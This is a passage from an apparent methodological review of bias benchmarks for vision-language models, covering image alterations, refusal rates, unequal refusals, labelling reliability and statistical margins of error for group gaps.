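| LLaVA-OneVision | PHASE | 10% of objects masked | −2.33 | −2.26 | 3% |

Changes in brightness usually moved the score by less than 10%. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* emphasises relative changes, but the raw scores in its appendix show that the largest percentages come from very small starting values. The 166% shift, for example, is a change of 1.88 points. The starting values may be small because YGap averages signed differences. If a model answers "yes" more often for men on questions about engineering and more often for women on questions about nursing, the two differences cancel.

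The results are a good reason not to rank models by small differences in score. On FACET, Qwen2-VL was originally the least biased of five models, with a score of 0.65 points, but the next two models scored 0.68 and 0.72, so their order meant little. When the researchers masked objects, Qwen2-VL became the second most biased.

#### What the alterations show about CLIP

The researchers also measured MaxSkew, the retrieval score, for five CLIP-type models on the same four benchmarks. Masking 10% of the objects lowered MaxSkew in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, while slightly blurring the background raised it in all 20. The largest increase was from 18.0 to 25.0 (scores multiplied by 100), for one version of CLIP on PHASE.

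The CLIP results don't fit well with Hirota and colleagues' conclusion that current evaluations reflect responses to features such as backgrounds "rather than actual gender bias". If backgrounds had produced most of the measured bias, blurring them should have lowered the skew. Perhaps a blurred background makes the person stand out, in which case the original photographs partly hid the models' response to gender.

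Some of the objects are also part of how people present their gender. The detector's list includes skirts, for example, and masking a skirt may remove some of the information whose effect the benchmark is meant to measure. A black rectangle or a blur can also change an answer just because it makes the picture look unusual.

#### Reporting how stable a score is

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark of real photographs without such features, because no one can label and balance every colour and background. They recommend publishing each bias score with its average relative change under alterations, Δ. They also suggest a combined score:

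adjusted bias = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

The weight α sets how much instability counts. In the paper's example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. But with α = 1, the adjusted scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still scores better. The order reverses only when α is above 2, and the paper doesn't recommend a value for α. Publishing the raw score for each alteration would be simpler and would avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

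Benchmark designers can also reduce the problem. Girrbach and colleagues cropped their photographs to the person, which removes much of the background. Hirota and colleagues used whole images because users rarely submit cropped ones. Counterfactual pairs are another option.

### When the model refuses to answer

A bias score also needs answers to compare. In their 2026 study of safety guardrails, Hirota and colleagues drew 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks and had people check every response. The table shows the percentage of responses that were refusals. "VLA-gender" is their name for the questions from Girrbach and colleagues.

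| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 27B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-Bench | 83 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| ModSCAN | 49 | 98 | 94 | 61 | 63 |
| VLA-gender | 97 | 98 | 90 | 86 | 71 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 35 | 41 | 61 |

A 97% refusal rate leaves only nine usable answers from the 300 prompts. The open models also refused often, so the problem isn't limited to commercial systems.

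These figures define refusal broadly enough to include "unsure", which is often the best answer to such questions. A high refusal rate may therefore mean that a model behaves well, but it still leaves too few answers to compare groups. A model that refuses to answer may also still have a stereotype. The LVLMs that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested rarely mentioned gender when describing an ambiguous picture, but mostly guessed "male" when pressed to give one.

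#### Developers' policies on questions about people

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card*, which draws on user data from 2023, even a model that is equally accurate for every group could cause unequal harm. OpenAI therefore made GPT-4V refuse most requests about sensitive traits.

Other developers have made different choices. *Safe-LLaVA* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly refused only 2.4% of the questions in one set about people's biometric traits and 8.6% in another. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, without "over-refusing" sensitive or controversial ones. This policy is general, and an overall refusal rate would not show how often a model refuses to guess a stranger's job, or whether it refuses more often for one group.

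#### Unequal refusals

If a model refuses more often for one group, discarding refusals hides the difference. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) showed this with text-only prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In another set, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

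Including the refusals didn't help, because most of the scoring tools scored a polite refusal as unbiased. Without refusals, one judge model flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, so Llama appeared to treat North Koreans more fairly because it refused to answer about them more often.

In the second set, the filter at first missed 20 refusals because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Missing them lowered the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

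Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers. One small model produced all the refusals, so the study doesn't show how common the disparity is, but the recommendation applies equally to VQA. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a related design with images in *Refusal as Silence*. They kept the picture and question the same and changed only the gender the user claimed in the prompt, to see how this affected GPT-4V's refusals.

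#### Presenting the photograph as the user's own

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by changing what the photograph is for. The prompt begins "I've attached my photo" and then sets a task that has nothing to do with the person's appearance:

- **Stories:** The model writes about an imaginary person, including the character's job, education and personality.
- **Explanations:** The model explains a term such as "eigenvalue", and a language model judges which group's explanation is more technical.
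- **Exam questions:** The model answers multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and medicine.

The photographs are close-up faces from FairFace. None of the five models in the refusal table refused any of these tasks.

The score is based on total variation distance, which measures how far each group's share of an outcome is from an equal share. For n groups,

TVD = ½ × sum over groups of |observed share − 1/n|

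score = 100 × TVD / (1 − 1/n)

Suppose a model makes the character a nurse in 25 of 100 stories about women and 10 of 100 stories about men. Women's share of the nurse stories is 25/35 = 0.71 and men's is 0.29. Each share is 0.21 away from an even split, so TVD is ½ × (0.21 + 0.21) = 0.21 and the score is 0.21 / 0.5 × 100, or about 43. The story score averages such values over the characters' jobs, fields of study, personalities, education and family situations. For exam questions, the shares are calculated from each group's accuracy.

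The researchers tested 20 models, including these five:

| Model | Stories, gender | Stories, race | Explanations, gender | Explanations, race | Exams, gender | Exams, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 35.1 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
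| InternVL3.5 14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The four commercial models averaged 19.0 on stories, compared with 29.3 for the open ones. In one pair of GPT-4o stories, the character was a mechanic for a male user and a nurse for a female user.

Hirota and colleagues also conclude that bias grows as tasks become more open-ended, but scores from different tasks aren't comparable. A job scores 100 if it appears only in stories for one gender, which can easily happen if the job is rare. An exam subject scores 100 only if the model gets every question wrong for one gender and some right for the other. If a model is about 90% accurate, an exam score of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy gap of 0.9 points.

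#### Whether this still measures bias in answers about images

The test measures whether a model treats users differently because of how they look. This matters, but the test does not measure whether the model makes stereotyped errors about people in images, such as calling a female doctor a nurse. A model could ignore the user's photograph completely, score zero on all three tasks, and still give stereotyped answers to "What is this person's job?"

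The story score may also depend heavily on stereotypes in the language model. Hirota and colleagues allow a model to match the character's gender to the user's, and count only differences in other traits as bias. Suppose a model makes 30% of its female characters nurses and 5% of its male ones, and matches the user's gender in 80% of stories. Female users then get nurses in 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25% of their stories and male users in 10%, which gives the score of 43 from the example above. If the model instead chose the character's gender at random, both figures would be 17.5% and the score would be zero, although the stereotype about nurses hadn't changed. Comparing only stories whose characters have the same gender would separate the effect of gender matching from that of the stereotype.

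The study gives another reason not to extend its results to VQA. Across the 20 models, correlations between scores on the three tasks ranged from only −0.11 to 0.21. If bias in stories doesn't predict bias in explanations, it is unlikely to reliably predict bias in answers about a picture.

For VQA, a more direct option is to ask questions whose answers are visible in the image, such as what a person is holding or which job their name badge shows. There is less reason for a model to refuse these questions, and researchers can compare errors and refusals between groups.

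### How reliable the group labels are

These comparisons all depend on someone deciding who belongs to which group. Labels for photographs usually record how a person looks to a stranger. *REVISE* (2020) explains that neither gender identity nor sex assigned at birth can be inferred from an image, and it calls perceived skin tone a "poor proxy for race".

For COCO, some researchers take gender from captions and others from people who labelled the images. Cabello and colleagues used captions so that they could treat all their datasets in the same way. The 66.3% agreement they report between the two sources sounds as if a third of the labels give the wrong gender, but the original comparison by Zhao and colleagues shows something different. Of 5,413 images with a gender label from captions:

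- 66.3% had the same label from people who looked at the image.
- 1.4% had the opposite label.
- 32.3% could not be reliably given a single gender, for example because the person was too small or the image showed both men and women.

When the captions and the human labels both gave one gender, they agreed 98% of the time (66.3 / 67.7). The main weakness of using captions is in selecting which images to label. Captions also missed many images that people could label. Of the 10,780 images to which Zhao and colleagues assigned a single label, the captions correctly labelled only 3,591.

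Swapped labels and unsuitable images affect a fairness score differently. If a share e of the labels in each of two equal-sized groups is swapped, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the real one. An error rate of 2% would therefore reduce a 10-point gap to 9.6 points. But if a third of the images show men and women together or tiny figures, the people labelled "men" and "women" may not be the people the questions are about, and the effect on the gap is hard to predict.

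Stricter labelling also has a drawback, because removing unclear cases removes some of the people for whom a stereotyped model is most likely to make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' workers marked 26.6% of the people in the photographs "unsure". They disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces, and people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

The workers' backgrounds seem to have mattered less. Of the workers, 63% were men and 77% were white, but two workers of different genders disagreed on a person's gender about as often as two of the same gender. The results for race and skin colour were similar. This suggests that a different mix of workers would have produced similar labels, but it doesn't show that the labels match how the people in the photographs would describe themselves.

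Most of these datasets also have only two gender labels, so results from them provide no evidence about non-binary people. Luo and colleagues were able to include non-binary and transgender users because their prompts stated the user's gender. Researchers working with photographs could ask the people shown to describe themselves. When that isn't possible, they can publish how they obtained the labels, report results for the "unsure" group separately, and check whether their conclusions hold with labels from another source.

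### How much of a gap could be chance

Even with perfect labels, a model will rarely be exactly as accurate on one sample of men as on one sample of women. If its true accuracy is p for both groups, and the samples have n₁ and n₂ independent questions, the difference will fall within the following margin of zero about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

If a model is about 70% accurate on two groups of 200 examples each, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy gap between them is 1.96 × √(0.21/200 + 0.21/200) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A benchmark of that size could easily show a 5-point gap for a model that treats both groups equally. With 1,056 examples in each group, the margin is 3.9 points.

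The second figure is the size of the VQA test by Xiang and colleagues. Applying the 3.9-point margin to the results they obtained without examples gives the ranges below. A positive gap means more errors on images of men.

| Model | Gap in error rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 6.42 | 2.5 to 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.61 | −2.3 to 5.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.31 | −4.2 to 3.6 |

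Only the range for Phi-3.5-vision excludes zero. The data for Qwen3-VL are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 5 points, so they don't show that the model is fair.

The ranges are approximate because a language model graded each answer from 0 to 1 instead of marking it right or wrong. For a given average, partial credit makes scores vary less, so the true margin may be smaller. It would be larger if several questions shared an image, since their errors would be related. The margin depends little on the assumed 70% accuracy. Even at 50%, where it is largest, it is 4.3 points, well below the gap for Phi-3.5-vision.

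Ruling out chance as the cause of the gap does not show that gender caused it. This test's questions about men and women come from different photographs, and the questions about men may be harder.

#### Larger samples and paired images

Detecting a small gap takes a very large sample. The test would need about 6,200 questions for each gender to bring the margin of error down to 1.61 points, the size of Qwen3-VL's gap.

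Counterfactual pairs give a more precise estimate of the gap than unrelated photographs, because both images in a pair are about equally difficult. Suppose a model answers 200 pairs and is right only about the man in 14 and only about the woman in 6. The gap is (14 − 6) / 200 = 4 percentage points. Only the 20 pairs with different results contribute to the uncertainty, and the margin of error is about 4.3 points, less than half the margin for unrelated photographs.

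#### Scores that can't be negative

Total variation distance uses absolute values, so chance alone can raise it. If a job appears in 10 stories, each equally likely to be for a man or a woman, its expected score is about 25. With 20 stories, the expected score is about 18. GPT-5's score of 14.5 for gender in stories could therefore include a lot of noise, depending on how many rare jobs and traits went into the average.

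*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses two checks that would help here. The study compares how closely CLIP-type models match statements to pictures of men versus women. To estimate uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples the images of each gender and recalculates the difference. To find the score expected by chance, it randomly swaps gender labels and recalculates the average absolute difference. For the story test, researchers could shuffle the users' gender labels a thousand times and recalculate the score each time. If the shuffled scores averaged 12, most of GPT-5's 14.5 would be noise.
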